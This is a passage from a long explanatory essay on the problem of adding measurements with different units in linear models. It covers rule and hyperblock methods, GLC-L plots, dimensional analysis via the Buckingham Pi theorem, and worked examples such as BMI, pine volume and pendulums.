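It then finds the largest box with one corner at zero and the opposite corner on the boundary. The volume of the box is y₁ × y₂ × … × yₙ, which is largest when yᵢ = 1 ÷ (n × aᵢ), so that every feature accounts for an equal share of the sum. If this would take a feature above 1, the method sets that feature to 1 and divides the rest of the sum among the others.

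When the boundary crosses every axis within the data's range, the box fills n! ÷ nⁿ of the region below it. That is half for two features, 22 per cent for three and less than 0.1 per cent for nine. The method then repeats the procedure on the n smaller regions each box leaves, so nine features could produce 1 + 9 + 81 + 729 = 820 rules after four rounds. Fung and colleagues reduce the number of rules by searching only regions that contain training cases and by limiting the rounds.

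### Choosing a rule for one patient

Even if the user sees only one rule, someone has to choose which one to show. Fung and colleagues note that the rule covering a new case may describe a very small region, which makes it a poor explanation. The largest possible box around the case also has a drawback, because the case often lies on the box's surface.

They therefore also suggest drawing a perpendicular from the case to the boundary and using the point where they meet as a corner of a box with the case at its centre. If this is done with raw measurements, the rule depends on the units. For the man of 175 cm and 70 kg, the results are:

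| Unit of height | Height range | Body weight range |
|---|---|---|
| Centimetres | 172.8–177.2 cm | 66.5–73.5 kg |
| Metres | 1.672–1.828 m | 69.999–70.001 kg |

Both boxes lie on the correct side of the same boundary, but the second would be an absurd explanation because it suggests that a gram or two matters. A perpendicular is the shortest path to the line, and measuring its length means combining centimetres with kilograms. A rule stated in the original units can therefore still have limits that depend on the choice of units. The largest-box method avoids this problem because changing a unit multiplies every box's volume by the same factor. Rescaling the features before drawing the perpendicular also removes the dependence on units, but it makes the rule depend on the range of the data.

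### Drawing the sum with GLC-L

Kovalerchuk's group also has a way to make the sum visible. Kovalerchuk and Dovhalets (2017), in *Constructing Interactive Visual Classification, Clustering and Dimension Reduction Models for n-D Data*, call it GLC-L, where GLC stands for General Line Coordinates. It works as follows:

1. Divide all the coefficients, and the threshold, by the coefficient with the largest absolute value.
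2. Turn each result k into an angle, arccos |k|, so that the largest coefficient gets a horizontal direction and a coefficient near zero gets an almost vertical one.
3. For each case, draw a segment for every feature at its angle, with a length equal to the feature's value. Segments with negative coefficients point left.
4. Join the segments end to end and project the final point onto the horizontal axis.

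A segment of length x covers a horizontal distance of kx, so the horizontal position of the final point equals the weighted sum. The threshold is a vertical line, and the class depends on which side of it the chain ends.

With the tumour rule's rescaled coefficients of 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the chain for the tumour that originally scored 11 ends at 6 + 4 + 12 = 22, past the threshold of 20. Measuring size in square centimetres gives a different drawing:

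| Feature | Angle, size in mm² | Angle, size in cm² | Share of horizontal distance in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 53° | 0° | 27% |
| Shape | 37° | 89.2° | 18% |
| Growth | 0° | 89.0° | 55% |

The same problem arises here, although Huber and colleagues tell readers that flatter segments, rather than steeper ones, correspond to features with larger contributions. This applies the argument from large coefficients to a plot, so GLC-L doesn't remove the dependence on units. The horizontal distances keep their proportions when the units change, so they are a better guide than the angles.

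The difference matters when analysts use the drawing to simplify a model. Kovalerchuk and Dovhalets describe an automatic procedure that removes features with little horizontal effect and a manual one in which the user inspects the angles and clicks on a feature to remove it. With raw measurements, a user of the manual procedure would remove size in the first drawing and shape in the second.

A nomogram, an older kind of diagram, avoids this problem. According to the review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), it has a scale for each variable so that people can work out a formula graphically. Changing from square millimetres to square centimetres would relabel the marks on the size scale without moving them.

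### Hyperblocks

A hyperblock is a rule that gives a minimum and a maximum for each feature. *Parallel Coordinates for Discovery of Interpretable Machine Learning Models* (2023) distinguishes it from a hypercube, which has the same side length for every feature. A hypercube makes little sense when the units are mixed, because a single length can't be in both kilograms and centimetres. A hyperblock has a separate length for each feature.

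Programs can build hyperblocks directly from data, without a linear model. One algorithm starts by treating every known case as its own block. It then takes two blocks of the same class and forms the smallest block that contains both. It keeps the larger block if no case of another class falls inside, and repeats this until no more blocks can merge. For example, if a man of 172 cm and 72 kg and a man of 178 cm and 80 kg both get the larger menu, the smallest block containing both covers 172–178 cm and 72–80 kg. *Discovering Interpretable Machine Learning Models in Parallel Coordinates* (Kovalerchuk and Hayes, 2021) shows that hyperblock models generalise decision trees, whose final groups are also boxes.

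Hyperblocks can describe patterns that a linear model can't. Huber and colleagues suggest that an expert could exclude temperatures below 35 °C and above 38 °C from the class of healthy people. In a linear model, a higher temperature always moves the prediction in the same direction.

Huber and colleagues also built blocks to match a given linear discriminant function. On the Wisconsin Breast Cancer data, with 683 cases and nine features, the function classified 98.1 per cent of cases correctly, and they represented it with 26 blocks, 13 of which contained only one case each. On the Ionosphere data, with 351 radar signals and 34 features, the function classified 90.88 per cent correctly, and 27 of the 45 blocks contained only one case each.

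In a single-case block, each feature's minimum equals its maximum, so the block hardly ever applies to a new case. In the Ionosphere data, the function had misclassified 32 cases: all 27 of the isolated cases and five in a block of 100. Huber and colleagues acknowledge that the blocks' higher accuracy comes mainly from single-case blocks. They measured this accuracy on the cases used to build the blocks, so it is weak evidence of accuracy on new patients.

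### Smaller models and new cases

Snyder and colleagues deal with much of this problem by deleting single-case blocks that don't merge with others and blocks that add too few cases to those covered by larger ones. They also drop a feature's limits from a block whenever this lets in no training case of another class. On the breast cancer data, they use ten-fold cross-validation, testing the model on a different tenth of the data each time.

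| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | 93.5% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 95.4% |
| Support vector machine | 96.3% |
| Simplified hyperblocks | 96.6% |
| Neural network | 96.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 96.9% |
| Random forest | 96.9% |

The simplified model averaged 9.8 blocks and 28.4 clauses, where a clause is the range for one feature in one block. The largest block for benign tumours covered 93 per cent of the benign cases with only four clauses. Snyder and colleagues took the other models' results from a master's thesis, Huber (2024), *Human-Centered Machine Learning with Interpretable Visual Knowledge Discovery*. The thesis's own hyperblocks reached 97.7 per cent accuracy, but with 37.7 blocks and about 339 clauses. The simplified blocks classified about eight more of the 683 cases correctly than linear discriminant analysis did, but their accuracy ranged from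 92.5 to 100 per cent between folds, so the two methods may be equally accurate.

Handwritten digits are a harder test, because each image has 784 pixels. To tell 2 from 7, the simplified model used an average of 44 blocks and 749 clauses and was right 98.9 per cent of the time. For all ten digits, it used 2,534 blocks and 1.43 million clauses, or about 564 clauses per block, and its accuracy was 94.4 per cent. Snyder and colleagues compare this with 92.4 per cent for an early linear classifier and 99.77 per cent for a neural network. Few people would read a rule with 564 conditions, though Snyder and colleagues argue that a person can trace each of the hyperblock model's decisions.

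These data sets are an odd choice for testing a remedy for mixed units. The nine breast cancer features are all grades from 1 to 10, the digit features are all pixel brightnesses, which Huber and colleagues call homogeneous, and the Ionosphere features are all components of radar signals. Huber and colleagues did try interactive rules on wheat grains, whose features include areas and lengths. Two regions they drew by hand gave rules with accuracies of 95.7 and 99.3 per cent on the data used to make them. The results show that rules can match a linear model's accuracy on some data, but they hardly test whether rules help an expert working with mixed units.

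### What happens outside the blocks

In the test on all ten digits, the blocks covered only 70 per cent of the test images. For the rest, the program used its vote among known cases, which counts matching features. Snyder and colleagues also tried ordinary distances but found they hurt interpretability and were not especially accurate. In the breast cancer study, two cases match on a feature if their values differ by no more than a quarter of that feature's standard deviation, and the five known cases with the most matches vote.

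This method doesn't depend on units and never adds centimetres to kilograms. With the earlier standard deviations of 7 cm and 15 kg, two men would match on height if they were within 1.75 cm of each other and on body weight if they were within 3.75 kg. Converting the measurements to inches and pounds would convert these limits too.

But the method still needs an exchange rate between centimetres and kilograms. A match within 1.75 cm counts as much as a match within 3.75 kg, and only the spread of the data justifies this. Snyder and colleagues say that an expert could set better limits. The count also doesn't reflect how far a feature is from matching. Suppose we compare two men with a man who is 175 cm tall and weighs 70 kg. If both also weigh 70 kg, but one is 177 cm tall and the other 200 cm, each gets one match, although the shorter man is obviously more similar.

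### The missing trade-off

The rule for men between 170 and 180 cm gives a weight limit of 65.1 kg but no exchange rate between height and weight. A reader has to work out the rate by comparing neighbouring rules and noticing that the limit falls by 6.25 kg for every 10 cm, which is the original 1.6 cm per kilogram. A user who sees only one rule can't do this. The 65.1 kg limit comes from that rate, so an expert who wants to know why it isn't 60 or 70 kg still needs the formula.

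The steps don't show which feature matters more either. To decide that, Kovalerchuk and colleagues had to ask an expert for the smallest differences that matter, which they call "insensitivity units". Their steps of 10 m and 50 kg made length more important when the units were 2 m and 5 kg, but weight more important when the weight unit was 25 kg.

This compares coefficients in another form. Because the staircase follows the line, a step of 10 m and 50 kg means one metre counts as much as 5 kg. Two metres then count as much as 10 kg, so they count more than 5 kg but less than 25 kg. Multiplying each coefficient by the expert's unit would give the same two answers without the staircase. The expert's judgement may well be a better scale than a standard deviation, but it doesn't come from the rules.

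Correlated features cause the same difficulties for rules as for the weighted sum. In the example of height and arm span, the standardised coefficients were 1.28 and −0.72. Suppose a model predicts high energy use when the sum is above zero. For people whose arm span is 0 to 1 standard deviations above average, the staircase sets the minimum height at 0.28 standard deviations above average. For an arm span of 1 to 2, the minimum is 0.84. Because of the negative coefficient, people with longer arms must be taller to count as high users. If a new sample changes the coefficients, these limits will change too.

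Blocks can be built directly from data without using coefficients. But when Snyder and colleagues simplify a block, they use a linear model to decide the order in which they try to remove features. If two features are similar, that order can determine which one remains. As with the lasso, a doctor might see only that feature in the rule and wrongly conclude that the other doesn't matter.

Rules can also make a simple relationship harder to understand. Suppose a vet wants to find cats heavier than 5 kg by weighing each owner on a bathroom scale, first holding the cat and then without it. The linear rule is to subtract the second reading from the first and check whether the result is above 5. If the owners weigh between 50 and 100 kg, a staircase of threshold rules accurate to 250 g would need one rule for each half-kilogram of the owner's weight, or 100 rules.

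## Building inputs that can meaningfully be combined

Rules avoid adding kilograms to centimetres by not summing the inputs. Dimensional analysis keeps the sum but changes the inputs. The analyst multiplies and divides measurements until their units cancel, then fits a model to the resulting dimensionless features. These features have the same values in any system of units, so adding them doesn't mix units. The hard part is finding suitable features, and for some data none exist.

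### The Buckingham Pi theorem

The method rests on a theorem that the American physicist Edgar Buckingham published in 1914. Suppose that a quantity depends on several inputs through a law that holds in every system of units. Then the quantity equals a product of powers of the inputs that has the right unit, multiplied by some function of dimensionless features. The number of independent features is

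dimensionless features = inputs − independent units

Shen, Davis and colleagues (2014), in *Dimensional Analysis and Its Applications in Statistics*, apply this to the stopping distance of a car. The five inputs are the speed v, the driver's thinking time t, the mass m, the braking force F and the friction coefficient μ, which has no unit. Their units involve kilograms, metres and seconds, so 5 − 3 = 2 features remain:

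distance ÷ (vt) = some function of Ft ÷ (mv) and μ

The left side compares the stopping distance with the distance the car covers while the driver is thinking. The first feature compares the momentum that the force could remove in that time with the momentum the car has. An analyst now has to learn a function of two inputs instead of five, but the theorem doesn't determine that function.

Units that always occur in the same combination count as one. For example, three speeds involve metres and seconds only as metres per second, so they have one independent unit and can be combined into two independent dimensionless features, such as v₂ ÷ v₁ and v₃ ÷ v₁.

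### Body weight and height

For body weight and height, the count is 2 − 2 = 0. Any product of powers of the two still contains kilograms or metres unless both powers are zero. A third quantity is necessary, and density is a natural choice because its unit, kg/m³, contains nothing new. In the product weightᵃ × heightᵇ × densityᶜ, the units cancel if

a + c = 0 (kilograms)

b − 3c = 0 (metres)

Setting a = 1 gives c = −1 and b = −3, so the feature is

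body weight ÷ (density × height³)

The human body is about as dense as water, at 1,000 kg/m³. For the man of 70 kg and 1.75 m, the feature is 70 ÷ (1,000 × 1.75³), or about 0.013. His body would fill 1.3 per cent of a cube with sides equal to his height.

That is easy to picture, but doctors use the BMI instead, which divides weight by height squared and gives 22.9 kg/m² for the same man. Its units don't cancel, so the same division in pounds and inches gives 0.03, and the obesity threshold of 30 works only with kilograms and metres.

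The square comes from measurements of people. Heymsfield, Sorkin and colleagues (2024), in *Weight/height2*, trace it to the Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet, who compared the weights of 12 short and 12 tall adults of each sex in 1835. He concluded that weight rises almost exactly as the square of height. His figures for men imply a power of only about 1.6, but later data supported the square. The astronomer Benjamin Gould found the same rule in 1869 among 16,377 soldiers of the American Civil War, and a recent sample of 614 white American men in their twenties gives a power of 2.09.

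If tall adults were enlarged copies of short ones, weight would scale with height to the power of 3, as both Quetelet and Gould realised. But tall people have relatively long legs and small heads. According to *Human bipedalism and body-mass index*, the power is close to 3 in fish, fin whales and rodents, so humans are unusual.

The dimensionless feature is therefore the worse measure of build. With only weight, height and density as inputs, the only law consistent with the theorem is that weight equals a constant times density times height cubed, and adults don't follow it. A man of 1.90 m with the same build as the man in the example would weigh 82.5 kg by the square rule. Both men have a BMI of 22.9, but the dimensionless feature is 8 per cent lower for the taller man. A doctor who used it to screen for underweight would flag too many tall people.

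BMI became established by passing tests of this kind. Heymsfield and colleagues recount that the statistician R. T. Benn proposed in 1971 that a good index of obesity should be independent of height and closely related to body fat. A year later, Ancel Keys and co-workers compared several indices by similar criteria and named Quetelet's the body mass index. *Allometric multi-scaling of weight-for-height relation in children and adolescents* lists criticisms of BMI, including that it ignores muscle mass and bone density and doesn't allow for differences between the sexes and ethnic groups, but none of these criticisms is about its unit.

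A combination of measurements can be meaningful even if its units don't cancel, and cancelling units isn't enough to make it meaningful. For example, a patient's height divided by the length of his car has no units, but the ratio isn't meaningful.

### Pine trees and paper helicopters

Dimensional analysis does better with objects that follow simple physical or geometric laws. Using an approach that Vignaux and Scott had outlined for regression in 1999, Shen and colleagues predicted the volume of wood in 70 pine trees from their diameter d and height h. An ordinary linear model gave

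volume = −45.3 + 77.2d + 0.12h

with lengths in feet and volume in cubic feet. All three quantities involve only length, so dividing by powers of the height leaves volume ÷ h³ as the output and d ÷ h as the only feature. Fitting the output to the square of that feature gave a coefficient of 0.4363, which means

volume = 0.4363 × d² × h

The difference is clearest for the shortest and tallest trees (volumes in cubic feet):

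| Tree | Measured | Ordinary linear model | Dimensionless model |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.383, h = 33 | 2.2 | −11.8 | 2.1 |
| d = 1.95, h = 104 | 163.5 | 117.7 | 172.5 |

The ordinary model predicts a negative volume for the shortest tree. The other model's coefficient is the same in feet and metres, and it can be compared with the coefficient for a cylinder, whose volume is 0.785 × d² × h, where d is diameter and h is height. The comparison shows that a pine holds about 56 per cent as much wood as a cylinder of the same diameter and height.

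This result didn't require dimensional analysis. When Shen and colleagues regressed the logarithm of volume on the logarithms of diameter and height, they got powers of 1.943 and 1.054, which add up to 2.997, almost exactly the 3 that a volume requires. We can also learn little about mixed units from the trees, because every input is a length.

The new model is harder to read in one respect. An extra foot of height always adds 0.12 cubic feet in the ordinary model, but in the dimensionless one it adds 0.44 cubic feet if the tree is a foot thick and 0.11 if it is half a foot thick. The dimensionless model has a constant slope only for its own feature, (d ÷ h)², which foresters don't measure directly.

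Ratios can also create correlations. Even if volume, diameter and height were unrelated and their logarithms had equal variance, the logarithms of volume ÷ height³ and diameter ÷ height would have a correlation of 0.67, because both ratios contain height. Shen and colleagues mention this risk. The shared height doesn't explain the pine result, since the regression without ratios gave nearly the same powers.

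Their second example does mix units. They dropped paper helicopters and predicted the flight time from mass, rotor radius, air density, gravity and drop height. Their only dimensionless feature was mass ÷ (air density × radius³), which has the same form as the feature for the human body. They tested just four designs, and their formula closely predicted the flight times in eight further trials. Earlier experiments with separate features used 9, 64 and 128 runs, but those experiments were partly meant to discover which features matter, whereas Shen and colleagues took their list from physics. They warn that leaving out a relevant quantity can cause severe problems.

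### Experiments with pendulums and plants

Villar and colleagues tested the method on a weight swinging on a spring. They wanted to use regression to find the formula for its total energy in terms of the weight's mass m, momentum p and distance q from the pivot, the spring's stiffness k and natural length L, and gravity g. They first listed every product of powers of the inputs up to a fixed limit, which gave 187,500 candidate terms. Only 286 of these were dimensionless.

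A linear regression on the 286 terms recovered the correct formula, with errors as small as the computer's precision allowed. If z is the depth of the weight below the pivot, the formula is

energy ÷ (kL²) = ½ × p² ÷ (mkL²) + ½ × (q ÷ L)² − q ÷ L + ½ − mgz ÷ (kL²)

This linear model's inputs combine masses, lengths and times, yet each coefficient is a pure number that stays the same in any system of units. A regression on all 187,500 terms was too demanding to run, so Villar and colleagues added 500 random terms with units to the original 286. The regression then failed to find the formula, and its mean squared error on new cases was ten times as large. They report no test with 500 extra dimensionless terms, so some of that failure may come from having more terms to choose from.

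In another experiment, closer to everyday regression, they simulated how vegetation spreads in dry land and used linear models to predict its average density after 200 days. The simulation's 16 parameters, such as rainfall and the rate at which soil loses water, have units built from litres, grams, days and metres, so they can be combined into 16 − 4 = 12 independent dimensionless features. Models using these features and their inverses had a typical error of about 3.5 grams per square metre on new cases, compared with 5.1 for models using the raw parameters and their inverses.

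Using four units was a choice. A litre is a thousandth of a cubic metre, so one could express it in metres and have 13 features. Villar and colleagues kept litres separate because water volumes and distances along the ground never convert into each other in this model. Some of the features are easy to understand, such as the rate of soil water loss divided by the rate of infiltration, but others aren't, such as the infiltration rate times a saturation constant, divided by the product of rainfall and the rate at which water becomes plant matter.

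Their last test used neural networks to predict the motion of two weights hanging from two springs, one below the other. One network received inputs with units and the other received dimensionless inputs. The errors, relative to the size of the motion, were:

| Test cases | Inputs with units | Dimensionless inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 0.0055 | 0.0061 |
| All quantities containing kilograms multiplied by 3 to 7 | 0.3669 | 0.0089 |
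| Wider range of masses, lengths and stiffnesses | 0.1885 | 0.0435 |

On familiar cases, the network with ordinary inputs did slightly better, but by well less than the variation between runs. The second test strongly favours dimensionless inputs by design, because multiplying every mass, stiffness and momentum by the same factor leaves those inputs unchanged, so these cases were hardly new for that network. The third test is better evidence because it also changed the ratios, and the dimensionless network's error was still less than a quarter of the other network's.

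### A newer method

Tarrus and Gisbert (2026), in *Dimensionally consistent surrogate modelling through dimensional analysis and harmonic expansions*, also start with dimensionless features but fit a sum of sines and cosines to them. They multiply this sum by a product of inputs that has the same unit as the output. The model is linear in its coefficients, so ridge regression can fit it.

For a simple pendulum, dimensional analysis alone shows that the period is proportional to √(length ÷ gravity). A model with this relationship built in explained 99.8 per cent of the variance in new data after training on measurements at five lengths. A second model, which had to learn the power of length, explained only 31 per cent with 12 lengths and needed 60 to match the first. This comparison exaggerates the benefit because, with 12 lengths, the procedure chose the second model's three parameters by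 their fit to just two held-back measurements. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of all the training data would have been a fairer comparison.

Tarrus and Gisbert also succeed in modelling the light from a hot body, where Villar and colleagues' method failed. They include Planck's constant among the inputs, which leaves one dimensionless feature. Without noise, their waves explained 100 per cent of the variance, compared with 98.8 per cent for a neural network. Both models had the same feature, so the gap reflects how they fit a curve, not how they treat units.

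In a test on 43 satellite measurements of the universe's background radiation, the data didn't determine which product of inputs belonged at the front of the formula. One fit gave a power of 0.4 where theory gives 0, yet both versions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variance. Across 500 resamples, the power averaged 0.15, with a standard deviation of 0.36. Two models can therefore have correct units and nearly identical predictions but different formulas.

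Their hardest problem was to map how chaotic a double pendulum's motion is for each pair of starting angles. Angles have no units, so dimensional analysis contributed only a scale factor. The best model explained 93 per cent of the variance in new cases. Its units were correct, but it had about 1,900 coefficients, too many for anyone to work through by hand.

### Choosing among equivalent features

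Any product of dimensionless features is also dimensionless, so the analyst has infinitely many to choose from, and the theorem provides no ranking. According to *The Algebra of Units* (2026), a search for features built around a machine's own characteristic scales recovers ones engineers already know, such as the Mach number, and separates them from equivalent but less interpretable alternatives.

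Researchers have tried to automate the choice. *A Tutorial on Dimensionless Learning* (2025) describes SLAW, an early algorithm that used linear regression to find power laws, and dates the first combination of the theorem with neural networks to 2021. In the newest system, described in *AI Buckingham* (Cheng, Zhang and He, 2026), a language model reads a description of the problem, checks the units and runs numerical tools that look for the feature with the most mutual information. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Cheng and colleagues prefer it to methods based on slopes, whose rankings change when the inputs are rescaled. Multiplying a feature by ten or cubing it doesn't change its mutual information.

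The system recovered established relationships in several areas of physics. From 182 measurements of heat rising through a fluid, for example, it found a power of the Rayleigh number, the standard feature for that problem. For the friction of air on a surface, however, it selected a product of four dimensionless numbers raised to the powers −2/3, −2/5, −3/5 and 2/3. This product brings 144 data points close to a single curve, but a reader would struggle to say what it measures.

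### Logarithms of quantities with units

Logarithms are attractive for linear models because they turn products and ratios into sums and differences, but scientists disagree about whether a quantity with a unit can have a logarithm. Lee and colleagues argue that the result is meaningless. The natural logarithm of 70 kg is 4.25 and that of the same weight in pounds is 5.04, yet neither number has a unit to explain the difference. They recommend dividing by a reference quantity first, as chemists do when they define pH. *Dimensional Analysis and Physical Laws* argues instead that the logarithm is dimensionless whatever its input, and points out that many physical laws contain logarithms of volumes or temperatures.

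The dispute has little practical effect on an ordinary regression with an intercept. Switching from kilograms to pounds adds 0.79 to the natural logarithm of every weight, and the intercept absorbs the change. The coefficient of log weight stays the same, unlike the coefficient of weight itself. In a model without an intercept, the coefficient of log weight can change too.

### When there is no physical law

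Villar and colleagues require the user to know the unit of every input and to supply every relevant constant. In physics this is often possible. For the Mifflin-St Jeor equation, it fails badly. Body weight, height and age have three independent units, so no dimensionless feature exists. Energy per day has the unit kg·m²/s³, and the only formula that the theorem allows is

energy per day = constant × body weight × height² ÷ age³

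If the constant is chosen so that the formula gives the correct 1,649 kcal for the man at 30, it gives 206 kcal for him at 60, while the Mifflin-St Jeor equation gives 1,499 kcal. Avoiding this absurd result requires constants from biology, such as the energy a kilogram of tissue uses or a typical lifespan, and no theory supplies a complete list of them.

Lee and colleagues describe a related result that the psychologist Duncan Luce proved in 1959. If all quantities have a true zero, each input's unit can change independently, and any such change only multiplies the output by a constant, then the formula must be a product of powers of the inputs. This supports Kovalerchuk's view that laws of nature don't add unlike quantities, but only for formulas whose constants have no units. The result doesn't apply to the Mifflin-St Jeor equation because its coefficients change along with the units.

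Lee and colleagues add that removing units is harder outside the physical sciences, where it is often unclear which dimensions are basic. Even when medical measurements have well-defined units, there may be no way to build unitless inputs from them. The formula 5(blood pressure) + 3(body temperature) + 7(BMI) has three inputs and three independent units, so the number of unitless inputs is again zero.

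A doctor could still divide each measurement by a normal value, such as 120 mmHg, 37 °C and a BMI of 22. The formula becomes

600 × (pressure ÷ 120) + 111 × (temperature ÷ 37) + 154 × (BMI ÷ 22)

Dividing each input by a fixed value makes it a pure number, but this is only a change of unit, so all patients keep their old scores. For temperature, the ratio also depends on the scale. A fever of 40 °C is 8 per cent above normal in degrees Celsius but 1 per cent above normal in kelvins. The doctor still needs evidence that a rise of five points in BMI offsets a fall of 7 mmHg in blood pressure.
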